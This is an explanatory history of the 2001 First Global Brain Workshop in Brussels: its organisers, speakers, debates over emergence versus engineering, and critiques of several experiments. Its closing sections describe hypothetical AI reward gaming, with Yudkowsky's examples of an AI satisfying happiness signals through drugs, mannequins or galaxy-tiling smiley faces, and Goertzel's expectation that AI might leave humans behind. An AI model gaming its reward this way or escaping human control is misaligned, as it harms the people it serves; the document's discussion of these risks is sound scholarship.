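# The First Global Brain Workshop, Brussels, July 2001

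## What was the workshop, and who took part?

The First Global Brain Workshop was a small research meeting held at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) from 3 to 5 July 2001. Its subject was the idea that people, computers and the Internet are together becoming one intelligent system, a "global brain". Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher at the VUB, chaired the meeting, and the Global Brain Group, an international association of researchers, organised it. Most of the evidence about it comes from the organisers' own programme, abstracts, papers and newsletter. Ben Goertzel, an artificial intelligence researcher who spoke there, added a short recollection ten years later.

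### The idea and the group behind it

In *The Global Brain FAQ*, published on Principia Cybernetica Web, a website he co-edited, Heylighen defines the global brain as the intelligent network that all the people on the planet form with their computers and the communication links between them. Nobody controls this network, and its "thinking" goes on in all its parts at once. The name comes from Peter Russell's book *The Global Brain*, which Heylighen dates to 1983 and Goertzel, writing in H+ Magazine in 2011, to 1982. Similar ideas appeared in the first half of the twentieth century, when the theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", a mental layer of society, and H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a unified system of knowledge open to everyone. Heylighen uses "world brain" as a rough synonym of "global brain" in the FAQ.

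The term "superorganism" came up constantly in this circle. It means a society viewed as one living system whose members act somewhat like cells. On this view, the information network is the nervous system, and people and their tools, buildings and cars make up the body. Industry is the metabolism, which takes in ores, water and oil, turns them into goods, and recycles or excretes what is left. Such comparisons go back to the ancient Greeks, and by themselves they are little help in making predictions.

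The prediction comes from the second term, the metasystem transition. Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist, used it for an evolutionary step in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. Heylighen thought a global brain would be another such step. If so, the brain comparison is more than a figure of speech, because it implies that something more intelligent than its human parts will emerge.

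Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn began the Principia Cybernetica Project in 1989, and Heylighen joined them a year later. Heylighen (1994), in *Principia Cybernetica Information Server*, described its aim as the "computer-supported collaborative development of an evolutionary-systemic world view". The members wanted to use evolutionary theory and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in all kinds of systems) to take up old philosophical questions, working together over computer networks. They put up a website in 1993, when the web was still new. Goertzel (2000), in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, judged that the site had not started a revival of cybernetic philosophy. He thought the idea of a global brain had come much further in the same decade, partly through discussions on an e-mail list.

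That list belonged to the Global Brain Group, which dates from 1996. Accounts differ on who founded it. Heylighen's FAQ names him and Goertzel as founders, with Heylighen as chair, and his 1999 page on Principia Cybernetica Web, *Organizations Associated with Principia Cybernetica*, also credits both men. Goertzel wrote in 2000 of a list "that Heylighen created", and in H+ Magazine he named Heylighen alone as the founder of the group. Part of the difference may lie in what each meant by "the group". Heylighen meant a small assembly of people who had published on the subject and who steered the mailing list from behind the scenes, while Goertzel meant the list itself.

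The list was closed, and applicants had to explain their interest before Heylighen let them in, because he wanted to keep the quality of discussion high. He also hoped the group would become an "authoritative" voice on the global brain, and mentioned that it might one day organise congresses.

### From Silicon Valley to Brussels

The first plan was for a much bigger conference than the Brussels workshop. Heylighen reported it at the end of 2000 in the project's newsletter, which survives in Principia Cybernetica Web's *PCP-news digest* (2000). The mailing list had become more active, and its members wanted to hold a conference on the global brain in San Francisco, near Silicon Valley, at the end of 2001. Goertzel was to be overall chair, with Heylighen, Joslyn and the physicist Gottfried Mayer-Kress as the rest of the committee.

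By the next issue, for January and February 2001, the organisers had split the plan into two meetings. A small preparatory workshop would take place that summer, probably in Brussels, where the project had its European office. The large conference would follow in 2002, probably at San Jose State University, and the organisers were inviting Bill Gates and the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart to take part. Heylighen did not explain the change. Goertzel recalled in 2011 that the workshop was based partly on his suggestion, which is consistent with his part in the original plan. The organisers called the Brussels meeting "GBrain 0" for short, a name that suits a rehearsal for a larger event.

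The Global Brain Group's *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), the web page that announced the workshop, set four goals:

- to bring together a small, selected group of researchers working on the theory or applications of the global brain;
- to discuss every side of the subject intensively and find out where the approaches differed and where they converged;
- to try to agree on a general definition of the global brain;
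- to start on the programme for the large conference, now due in Silicon Valley in summer 2002.

The third goal is a little surprising, since the page opens with a definition close to the one in Heylighen's FAQ. Evidently the organisers did not assume that everyone they had invited shared that definition.

The organisers also set four conditions for contributions. A talk had to deal with systems in which people and technology interact. Those systems had to show brain-like abilities such as learning, deciding or solving problems, and the abilities had to arise from many components together, not just one or a few. Finally, the work had to have applications or implications that could reach the whole globe. Strictly applied, the first condition excludes an intelligence made only of machines, and the third excludes a single master computer. The organisers were not always strict, at least with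 the people they invited. Ben Houston's abstract is about ways to augment the human intellect, including neural implants, and does not mention a network.

The VUB and the Fund for Scientific Research–Flanders paid for the meeting. The Global Brain Group ran it with a research community on "integrating worldviews", which the VUB's Center Leo Apostel coordinated. Registration was free but required the committee's approval, and the organisers capped attendance at thirty so that discussion would be intensive. A few places were open to people without a paper if they could explain clearly why the subject interested them.

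### The speakers and their talks

Heylighen had a committee of eight: Stephan Bugaj and Goertzel from the New York software company Webmind, Joslyn and Luis Rocha from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Joël de Rosnay from the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie in Paris, Bruce Edmonds from Manchester Metropolitan University, Ivan Havel from Charles University in Prague, and Bryan Thompson from Global Wisdom in Washington.

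Some speakers joined the programme as members of the Global Brain Group. The organisers invited Houston and Mayer-Kress by name, although Mayer-Kress was already a member. Others submitted abstracts of 400 to 500 words, and the committee chose among them for quality and relevance. The table follows the timetable as it stood on 21 June 2001, with subjects taken from the Global Brain Group's page of abstracts. The timetable gives only surnames, so the order of Heylighen's two talks is inferred from the theme of each day.

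| July | Speaker | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Francis Heylighen | Vrije Universiteit Brussel | Why a global superorganism must evolve a brain |
| 3 | Cliff Joslyn | Los Alamos National Laboratory | What "global brain" could mean; knowledge systems and social control |
| 3 | Parker Rossman | Retired, formerly Yale | Universities and a global encyclopedia |
| 3 | Gottfried Mayer-Kress | Pennsylvania State University | Conferences and time-scales in the emergence of global brains |
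| 3 | Bill Hibbard | University of Wisconsin | Network diameter and emotional values |
| 3 | Bruce Edmonds | Manchester Metropolitan University | Why the whole Internet cannot evolve into a brain |
| 3 | Susantha Goonatilake | New School for Social Research, New York | Merging of genetic, cultural and machine information |
| 4 | Joël de Rosnay | Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, Paris | Brain–computer interfaces; selection among Internet nodes |
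| 4 | Francis Heylighen | Vrije Universiteit Brussel | Technologies for an intelligent web |
| 4 | Johan Bollen | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Experiments with web learning |
| 4 | Bryan Thompson | Global Wisdom, Washington | A "cognitive web" to support human thinking |
| 4 | Ben Goertzel | Webmind, New York | The Webmind AI Engine as cortex of the global brain |
| 4 | Craig Kaplan | iQ Company, California | Stock forecasts from collective intelligence |
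| 4 | Goertzel, Yuri Macklakov, Vladimir Red'ko | Webmind; Keldysh Institute, Moscow | Simulated evolution of web agents |
| 5 | Stephan Bugaj | Webmind, New York | Intelligence shared by people and computers |
| 5 | Ben Houston | Carleton University, Ottawa | Augmenting human intellect |
| 5 | George Pór | INSEAD; Community Intelligence Labs | Knowledge repositories for learning communities |
| 5 | Anthony Judge (with Nadia McLaren) | Union of International Associations, Brussels | Networks of organisations and world problems |
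| 5 | Vladimir Mokiy | Informological Institute, Moscow | Safety of the global brain project |
| 5 | Shann Turnbull | Macquarie University, Sydney | Design criteria for a global brain |

The speakers' professions varied widely, from a stock-picking entrepreneur to a retired scholar of universities. The group was still rather closed, as the chair and his committee took nine of the twenty slots, and Webmind alone had three. Ten of the eighteen lead speakers listed addresses in the United States, and the other eight were spread across six countries. Only three abstracts (Bollen's, Kaplan's, and the one by Goertzel, Macklakov and Red'ko) report results from the speakers' own experiments or simulations. Most of the other talks argued a position, surveyed technologies or proposed a design.

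Principia Cybernetica Web's newsletter for May to August 2001 confirms that about twenty people or teams spoke. It also adds three names to the list of contributors, all taking part from the United States. Rocha watched the first two days on video through a private website, then gave a talk by webcast and commented on what he had seen. Kirstie Bellman and Chris Landauer demonstrated MUDs, text-based virtual worlds in which many users can meet at once.

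### The discussions

Each day closed with a general discussion. On 3 July, participants discussed what the global brain is and how it evolves, and on 4 July, which technologies could support it. The organisers planned two parts for the last afternoon, one on how to design a global brain and one on what to do next, including the big conference and whether to turn the Global Brain Group into a formal institution.

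The Global Brain Group printed a list of seventy-three questions under eight headings at the foot of its abstracts page. Technology has the most, with seventeen. Ten questions concern possible dangers and five concern benefits. Some are about definition, such as whether the idea requires a superorganism and how a global brain differs from ordinary collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve more problems than its members can alone. Others are about whether the poor would be left out, whether the system could split into rival brains, whether it would have feelings, whether it would reduce humanity to an insect colony, and how to avoid "scare stories". Another is about who should control the global brain's development, and the suggestions listed are universities, governments, the United Nations, companies, grass-roots groups and the body that sets web standards.

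The list contains only the questions the organisers put up for discussion, without answers, so it doesn't show what anyone concluded or how many of the questions the participants reached. Some of it probably predates the meeting. Several questions, such as whether the global brain has a spiritual dimension and how it relates to Gaia (the hypothesis that the Earth is itself a living organism), appear almost word for word in Heylighen's FAQ, which the workshop's announcement already linked to in June.

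### Was it the first?

In the newsletter after the workshop, Heylighen called it "the first ever international meeting" on the topic. There is a good reason to doubt this: the University of Calgary's *World Brain / World Mind Workshop* page describes a meeting in Canada where specialists from "5 or possibly 6 countries" would discuss what a world brain is, why it needs to be beneficial, and how to prevent an undesirable one. Abraham Goodman, a retired Calgary professor, was the moderator.

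The introductory page carries no date, but other sources show that the Calgary workshop took place on 14 June 1997, four years before the one in Brussels. Skyrme (1997), in *I3 UPDATE No. 11*, a business newsletter of that month, gives this date and reports that the group had met "last weekend". The University of Calgary's registration form has a final fee period that ends on the same day. The workshop accompanied two education conferences, Ed-Media and Ed-Telecom, which CORDIS's *ED-MEDIA and ED-TELECOM '97*, a European Commission listing, places in Calgary from 14 to 19 June 1997.

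The Brussels organisers could easily have known about the Calgary event. The University of Calgary's tentative programme lists Mayer-Kress and Rossman as presenters, and both were on the Brussels timetable in 2001. Skyrme names only one speaker, Jan Wyllie, so it is less certain that the other two went to Calgary. According to the university's notes on the speakers, Mayer-Kress had written about "The Global Brain", and another speaker, Glynn Harmon, had given talks at several earlier conference sessions on the world brain, so Calgary may not have been the first either.

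Heylighen's claim is wrong as he worded it. The Calgary programme included time for the world brain and world mind as "organisms" and for their analogy with the human brain, and his own FAQ treats "world brain" and "global brain" as near-synonyms. Wells's world brain could still be considered a different subject, since much of Goodman's programme concerned world systems of libraries, archives, museums and encyclopedias, while the Brussels talks gave far more attention to making the web itself learn and solve problems. Heylighen could more safely have called Brussels the first international workshop under the name "global brain".

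## Would a global brain emerge by itself, or would people have to build it?

When Goertzel interviewed Heylighen for H+ Magazine in 2011, he recalled two main disagreements among the participants. The first was whether the global brain already existed in 2001 in roughly the form it would keep, or would exist in a much stronger sense after a sharp transition. The second was whether it would arise spontaneously from technology and social activity, or some group would have to engineer it. Goertzel admitted that he had described both disagreements crudely, and he did not say who had held which view.

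Heylighen replied that he was "nicely in the middle" on both. He thought the global brain partly existed already but would still bring some surprises. It would come partly from many people who weren't trying to build it, and partly from clever engineering. He had said much the same in 2001, in an abstract on the Global Brain Group's page. There he wrote that most of the global brain was emerging "bottom-up", through better channels for communication and trade. The hardest global problems would also need agreements from above, and his examples included the Kyoto protocol and the World Trade Organization.

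### The case for emergence

Heylighen's argument begins with the division of labour. People and organisations specialise because specialists produce more, and they then depend on each other for everything they no longer make. Those who specialise and trade have an advantage, so both trends continue. Goods, energy and information move faster and at less cost, which Heylighen called a reduction of "friction", and the average person's life improves.

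Falling friction also causes problems. People face more messages and options than they can attend to. A disturbance in one part of society spreads to many others, and a small fluctuation can reinforce itself and grow into a catastrophe, such as an epidemic or a financial collapse. An animal has a nervous system to filter signals and coordinate its parts. Heylighen concluded that society needs an equivalent to sort information for people, follow chains of cause and effect across the world, and help people agree on common values.

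He called this talk "Why the Global Superorganism Must Evolve a Brain", and the "must" is too strong. He explained why a global brain would be useful, but societies have often gone without things that would have helped them. Animals evolved better nervous systems because those with worse ones left fewer offspring. That kind of selection can't give global society a brain, because there is only one global society and it has no competitors.

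Joël de Rosnay proposed a mechanism in his abstract for the Global Brain Group. He called the global brain the "Cybiont" and treated people as its neurons. The links between them would strengthen or weaken with use, as connections in the brain do. To explain how new properties might appear suddenly, he borrowed a model that the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had used to think about the origin of life.

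In the model, someone repeatedly picks two buttons at random from a heap and ties them together with a thread. At first this produces only pairs and small clusters, but once there is more than half a thread per button, the clusters quickly join into one giant cluster. De Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links, and tentatively suggested that the threshold might again be 0.5 links per site. By his count, the Internet had 400 million users and an average of 50 links per site, so he concluded that new properties "will certainly emerge". With two billion users and 500 links per site, he expected a new form of life that would gradually become conscious of itself.

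His own figures count against this. Let *r* be the number of links per node in a random network. Every link has two ends, so the average node has 2*r* links, and a giant cluster forms when that average passes 1, which means *r* = 0.5. In a very large network, the share *S* of all nodes that belong to the giant cluster then satisfies

*S* = 1 − e^(−2*rS*).

At one link per node, *S* is already about 0.80, and at 50 links per node it is almost exactly 1. De Rosnay's web was at a hundred times the threshold, so if the model fits, the transition had happened long before the workshop, and going from 50 links to 500 could not cause another. Real links are not random and run in one direction, which changes the numbers but gives no reason to expect a second transition.

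A connected network also need not be intelligent. In Kauffman's theory, the buttons stand for molecules that help to produce one another, so joining enough of them can yield a chemical system that sustains itself. A link between two websites only lets a reader go from one to the other. Goertzel had made a similar point about software in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996. He thought a random population of intelligent programs would not become a brain, just as randomly connected pieces of cortex would not, because an intelligent system needs "clever organization" as well as clever parts.

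### Edmonds's objection

Bruce Edmonds thought that evolution could produce something like a global brain, but not by acting inside the Internet as a whole. In his abstract, also on the Global Brain Group's page, he wrote that evolution requires units that replicate, vary and undergo selection in response to an environment. Human beings are such units, and they presumably evolved brains because brains helped them survive. Memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from each other, are also units of this kind, as are some structures within the brain if theories of "neuronal Darwinism" are right.

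Edmonds argued that a culture cannot itself evolve through the processes inside it, however sophisticated they are. It could evolve only as a member of a population of cultures that reproduce and spread. The Internet is in the same position, since there is only one and it does not reproduce.

This directly challenges de Rosnay, who had compared the Internet to biological evolution because millions of people and programs try out solutions on it at the same time. That selection takes place among the parts. According to Edmonds, individuals who evolve separately within a community can improve their own fitness while the fitness of the whole drops slightly. If selection acts on the whole, the individuals lose some fitness. He added that belonging to a brain would therefore feel different from belonging to a community.

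Edmonds accepted that parts of the Internet could become brains, but they would first have to turn into distinct units that copied themselves reliably, and become quite complex before a brain was worth its "cost". The users' need for information would probably drive their evolution. He thought that people who tried to design processes to make the Internet intelligent would probably end up with a computer instead, and he recommended giving up detailed design for a more evolutionary approach.

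The objection is stronger against the idea that the whole network will become intelligent just by growing than against a planned system. A person's brain learns throughout life without reproducing, and it needed evolution only to supply the machinery for learning. If engineers could supply that machinery, a network could learn without ancestors. Edmonds would presumably answer that such a network would only compute, but he assumes the distinction between computation and intelligence in his abstract without defending it. Machine learning has since made that distinction harder to maintain, because engineers now design a training procedure and let much of the behaviour develop from data.

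One simulation at the workshop bears on the evolutionary half of his argument. Goertzel, Yuri Macklakov and Vladimir Red'ko modeled artificial agents that live in an Internet-like environment, where they mate and solve tasks to earn food. The agents could communicate in three ways, learn with neural networks and exchange information with "friends". In their abstract for the Global Brain Group, the three reported that the agents that evolved in the first simulations used none of these abilities. When food was plentiful, the agents spent 80% of their time mating and 20% solving tasks. When it was scarce, they combined this routine with random search.

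These were early runs, and the researchers were already considering changes that might give more intelligent agents an advantage. But the agents replicated, varied and underwent selection, as Edmonds required, and still found the simplest solution that worked. Evolution produces intelligence only where intelligence is an advantage, as Edmonds's remark about the resources a brain requires also implies.

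### The case for engineering

Goertzel wanted to build the central part of the global brain. In the title of his talk, he called the Webmind AI Engine, his company's AI system, the "cortex" of the global brain. In the H+ Magazine interview, he remembered presenting an advanced AI as an engineered "global workspace". The phrase comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts one difficult problem at a time to all its specialised parts so they can work on it together. Heylighen saw no particular reason why a global brain would need this. He argued that billions of people and computers can handle many hard problems in parallel, although everyone might need to hear about a pandemic at once. Goertzel replied that a future global brain might take on problems much bigger than any human could solve, and Heylighen agreed that the question deserved more work.

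Goertzel (2001) described the plan in more detail in *Webmind*, an article written three months before the workshop. He defined intelligence as the ability to "achieve complex goals in a complex environment". Webmind would combine modules for reasoning, language, memory and other functions, working on one shared network of concepts and relationships. Clusters of AI servers, each cluster a separate mind, would then "drive" the Internet. They would supply intelligence to commercial websites and pass slow background computations to ordinary people's computers through a sister system, Webworld.

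Goertzel expected two metasystem transitions on the way to a global brain. In the first, the Internet would become a coherent mind, and any part of it would be best explained by referring to the whole. In the second, that mind would fuse with the people using it. He was therefore firmly among those who expected a sharp transition. On whether a global brain would emerge by itself or have to be built, he was closer to the middle than his talk's title suggests. He conceded that people could guide the Internet but not control it, and he thought that interactions among AI systems would eventually shape it more than any design would.

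Goertzel's timetable was very optimistic. With funding, he expected a first version within 9 to 24 months and, a couple of years later, a program that could rewrite its own code and so become more and more intelligent. But Webmind Inc. had gone out of business in late March 2001, before the workshop, and the core of its AI team, which had once numbered fifty, was still working while looking for money. Goertzel also worried about how many settings the system needed and whether it would take more computing power than was available.

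Stephan Bugaj, also of Webmind, thought the first phase was fairly close but would consist of "augmented humans". In what he called an "off-the-cuff" abstract, he proposed better user interfaces, faster networks, better ways of finding data, and collaborative filtering, which recommends things to people based on what similar people have chosen. People could use the network as an extra memory. As they shared more context with machines, they would also find it easier to build and train AI systems. He expected these systems to remain worse than humans at some things for a long time. His plan depended much less than Goertzel's on a single overall design, because each improvement would be useful even if no global brain followed.

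### Would the machines leave?

Goertzel's abstract also connected the global brain with the Singularity, a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change extremely fast or hard to foresee. He and Heylighen disagreed about this. The fullest record of their disagreement is the 2011 interview in H+ Magazine, which may not match what they said in Brussels ten years earlier.

Heylighen expected a near-term transition to a much higher level of intelligence, and he thought "global brain" was the best name for it. He did not expect superintelligent, autonomous computers in the near term. He predicted that progress would follow an S-shaped curve, with nearly exponential growth at first, then steady growth, and finally a halt, rather than accelerate almost without limit. He suspected that the steady phase had begun around 2000, because people seemed too overwhelmed by change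 to keep innovating faster, but he called this impression "decidedly subjective".

Goertzel saw the global brain as one part of the Singularity. He expected someone, possibly his own team, to create human-level AI on a fairly small network of computers within a few decades. Connecting this AI to the global brain would make the global brain much more intelligent. He thought some AI systems would later leave "the whole human domain behind", while others would stay connected to people and therefore develop more slowly.

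Heylighen and Goertzel disagreed mainly about where intelligence comes from. Heylighen thought it develops through constant interaction with a complicated environment, so an AI would be of little practical use without the vast knowledge people had put on the Internet. His example was Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which he suspected relied on such data more than IBM liked to admit. Goertzel agreed about Watson but thought it was the wrong example, since it mostly looked up answers that people had already written. He thought a system with a real cognitive architecture would think about what it read and could arrive at quite different ideas.

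Both had a point. Today's large language models learned from vast amounts of human writing, as Heylighen's argument would suggest, but they can also produce new results and do long tasks on their own. A machine that depends on human knowledge to learn may still be able to act independently later, and Heylighen's argument was mostly about learning.

### Teaching the web to learn

Heylighen's second talk described a practical route that combined design with emergence. He divided the development of an intelligent web into four stages, taken from the evolution of the brain: reflexes, learning, thinking and discovery. He placed the web of 2001 at the reflex stage, because it processed complex signals but its links were fixed. At the learning stage, links between pages that people often used together would grow stronger.

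Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, had explained the later stages with the example of a dog that keeps licking a mirror. Its owner searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" and finds nothing. A thinking web would use spreading activation, in which each search word activates related concepts, more strongly where the links are stronger, and the activation spreads until it reaches a good answer or fades away. It would spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and so reach a document about animals that like to touch glass. At the discovery stage, the web might detect that most mirror-licking dogs had a certain nervous disease and infer that the licking was a symptom, even though nobody had entered that information.

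By the time of the workshop, Heylighen thought activation would need tighter control to stop it spreading everywhere. He proposed using a semantic web, in which software could use standard labels to identify what kind of thing each page or link was.

Johan Bollen's talk was about tests of the learning stage. His abstract is almost identical to that of *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, a paper he wrote with Heylighen. According to Principia Cybernetica, the two had already run the experiment twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time.

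The network had 150 pages, one for each of the most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. Bollen and Heylighen gave every possible link a small random strength. A visitor started at a random word, saw the ten words with the strongest links from it, and chose the one that seemed most closely related. The visitor could also ask for ten more. After each choice, the system applied simple rules:

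- **Frequency:** if someone went from A to B, the link from A to B gained 1 point.
- **Transitivity:** if someone went from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gained 0.5.
- **Symmetry:** if someone went from A to B, the link from B to A gained 0.3. Only the second experiment used this rule.

The smaller rewards limited the effect of mistaken links. A visitor might go from "cat" to "milk" to "cheese", for example, even though "cat" and "cheese" have little to do with each other. If later visitors ignored such a link, it stayed weak.

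Bollen and Heylighen estimated from the number of server requests and the usual length of a visit that about 600 people took part in each experiment. The network organised itself quickly. The first links from "mind" were random words such as "table", "order" and "figure". After 600 choices across the network, the list began with "thought", "idea" and "research", and after 2,400 it hardly changed. The words also formed nine clusters that made intuitive sense, including one for time and one for family and the body. At least six of the twenty strongest links in the second experiment were first rewarded through transitivity or symmetry, so these rules were producing useful links that visitors then confirmed.

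The first experiment had one clear fault, an "attractor effect" in which almost every path ended in the same group of closely linked words (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996, *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*). Other words got few visitors, and their links developed little. The symmetry rule reduced the problem by creating links that led back out of the group. The clusters in the two experiments overlapped by 76%, which suggests that the random starting strengths did not decide the outcome, though Bollen and Heylighen did not consider two runs enough to prove it.

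Bollen goes further in his workshop abstract, claiming that two experiments and a simulation showed the networks to "reliably and validly" match the users' shared mental models, meaning the associations in their heads. But in the full paper, Bollen and Heylighen acknowledge that the experiments did not directly measure those associations, so they added the simulation. In it, an artificial user with a known set of associations trained 20 networks, making 3,000 choices in each. The finished networks had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the artificial user's associations.

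The artificial user's associations came from the networks that people had trained earlier. The authors recognised that this was circular, but argued that any well-structured set would have served their purpose. That is reasonable if they only wanted to show that the rules can recover a pattern already present in someone's choices. But the tests did not show that the original networks matched what people had in mind, and none measured whether the new links helped anyone find information faster.

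The experiments are the best evidence from the workshop for Heylighen's middle position. The researchers designed the rules, and a meaningful structure emerged that none of them had specified. But it was small and on a single server, and it stored associations without solving any problems. Bollen and Heylighen wrote that to use all the rules on the real web, engineers would have to change how servers exchanged information. Engineers would also need some form of quality control, since a promising link can lead to a useless page.

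### Forecasting share prices

Craig Kaplan wanted to show that a network of people and computers could make better decisions than its members. *Forecasting Stock Prices Using Collective Intelligence* (Kaplan, 2001) describes a system in which people predicted the next day's closing price of any shares they liked. The system combined their predictions and gave more weight to people who had predicted the same share accurately before. Kaplan recruited from the mailing list of an environmental group, Save Our Shores, because he wanted ordinary people rather than professional traders. In return, his company donated at least one cent to the group for each forecast.

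The test covered eleven trading days, from 5 to 20 February 2001. Sixty-three people made 785 forecasts, which the system combined into 401 collective ones. Kaplan then simulated buying each share collectively forecast to rise and selling each one forecast to fall. The average gain was 0.11%, which beat the NASDAQ index by 12.40 percentage points, the S&P 500 by 5.68 and the Dow Jones by 2.25. He reported a less than 2% probability that chance alone would produce such a lead over the NASDAQ.

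The margins look impressive because the market fell. Someone who kept their money in cash would have beaten the NASDAQ by 12.29 points. The comparison is also uneven, since 0.11% is the average result of one-day trades, while the index figures are losses over the whole period. The kind of t-test used to check significance normally assumes independent results, but shares tend to rise and fall together, and all these trades took place in the same eleven days.

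Most of the forecasts were also barely collective. Of the 401, 368 came from one or two people, and trades on them gained an average of 0.02%. The 17 forecasts based on three people gained 1.73%, and the 16 based on four or more gained 3.23%. Kaplan took this trend as a sign of collective intelligence, but it depends on the 33 forecasts based on three or more people and was not significant at the usual 5% level, even on a one-tailed test. The figures are also not quite consistent, since the weighted average of the three groups is 0.22%, twice the overall gain he reported. Most importantly, he never compared the collective forecasts with those of the 63 individuals, although his own definition of collective intelligence required it.

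Kaplan accepted that he needed a longer test with more people. Economists later found better evidence that crowds can know something about shares. Avery and Chevalier studied stock picks posted by users of a website, and found that buying the shares with unusually many positive picks and betting against those with unusually many negative ones would have returned over 9% a year. Almost all of the benefit came from the negative picks, and the shares users recommended buying did no better than the market.

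## What would a global brain value, and who would control it?

A system that makes decisions for people has to rank some outcomes above others. Heylighen expected a global brain to take its values from everyone who used it. In his FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, he compared it to a market, which supplies whatever the public collectively wants, though a global brain could also serve tastes that few people share. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that machines would eventually influence its values more than people, and that the goals designers gave those machines therefore mattered a great deal.

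### Why Hibbard expected machines to dominate

In his workshop paper, *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, Hibbard defined the diameter of a network as the average shortest distance between pairs of nodes. (Mathematicians more often use the word for the longest such distance.) If every node links to every other, the diameter is 1. If *N* nodes form a line and each links only to its neighbours, the diameter is (*N* + 1)/3, so a line of 299 nodes has a diameter of 100.

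Irregular networks usually have much shorter distances, even with few links per node. For *N* nodes with *k* links each, Hibbard gave an approximate lower bound on the diameter *D*:

*D* ≈ log(*N*) / log(*k*).

A node with *k* links can reach about *k* others in one step, *k*² in two steps and *k*^*D* in *D* steps. It can therefore reach all *N* nodes in the network once *k*^*D* is about *N*.

Hibbard cited research that put the network diameter of mammal brains at about 2.6, from mice to whales, although their volumes span four orders of magnitude. Larger brains keep the diameter constant by having more connections per neuron. He thought brains needed a small diameter to learn, because feedback has to reach the neurons while the stimulus is still present. His source for this explanation was a personal communication from the physicist John Hopfield.

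People can't add connections so easily. Hibbard estimated that a person can know only about 200 others well and follow one or two conversations at a time. For 6 billion people, roughly the world's population in 2001, with 200 links each, the formula gives

log(6,000,000,000) / log(200) ≈ 4.2.

To bring the distance down to 2.6, each person would need about 5,800 links, nearly thirty times Hibbard's limit. He concluded that a global brain could keep growing only if its largest nodes were machines. A server linked to everybody would reduce the distance to about 2, since any two people would be connected through it.

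The numbers support this conclusion less than they seem to. Distance grows with the logarithm of the population, so ten times as many people with 200 links each would add just 0.43 of a step. The formula also ignores how long each step takes, although feedback depends on the total delay.

Hibbard raised another objection to his own argument, which is that neurons need fast feedback because they lack the kind of memory that could correct for a delay, but people can remember what they did and connect it with a later result. He answered that human memory is finite and so can't make up for unlimited delays. That is true, but it only rules out a network of unlimited size. It doesn't show that 4.2 steps are too many, or even the six that supposedly separate any two people on Earth.

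Hibbard's better reason for expecting machines to become the largest nodes was that people would want them to. Search engines such as Google already linked to a large share of all web pages and made information much faster to find. He expected the value of an intelligent server to rise with the square of the number of its users, and he suspected that most people would use only one, so the market would tend towards a monopoly. He was enthusiastic about the benefits. A machine that knew everyone would be a great matchmaker, and people who trusted the same machine would distrust each other less, but it would also have enormous power.

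### Machines without selfish aims

Hibbard thought that any intelligent system needs values, because learning requires a standard of success and failure. Evolution gave people mainly selfish values, and he thought this might be why decentralised societies, which let people work for themselves, had proved more stable and efficient than centralised ones. Designers could instead make a machine that valued human happiness and had no interests of its own. But companies and governments would have motives to build selfish machines, which he considered very dangerous, and he wanted the Global Brain Group to help educate the public about the danger.

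In his magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) explained how designers might make machines value human happiness. He rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he could imagine a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Engineers would instead train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The more powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat those predictions as rewards.

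He foresaw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so he took a mother's love for each of her children as his model. A machine that wanted human company might force itself on people, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it. He expected the public to support regulations requiring machines to love all humans, just as it supports safety rules for cars.

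### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which worked on making advanced AI safe, thought Hibbard's plan would be fatal. They argued about it for years, starting with politics. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) criticised the institute for neglecting the political process. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would make things safer. Hibbard (2003) replied that regulation was needed because AI would very likely be unsafe without it.

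On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that wanted signs of happiness could get them from a drug or from "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work well, he argued, only while it was too weak to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that this described a simple reflex, and that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world and learn to connect happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but that this had never made him want to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

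The example changed from mannequins to smiley faces in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a 2006 draft, he quoted Hibbard's column and asked whether such an AI would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. In a message to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2006) also pointed out that he had revised the plan in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as its reward for getting this right.

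Yudkowsky thought the revision made no relevant difference. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that an AI doesn't inspect its own code and reject it if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." A few days later, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Any computer can detect that two pictures differ, but nothing in the pictures determines whether both should count as smiles. Suppose the training examples include smiling people, dogs and boats, but no molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts the smiley faces as smiles and a rule that doesn't will both fit the examples perfectly, and the machine can't use more computing power to work out which one its designers wanted.

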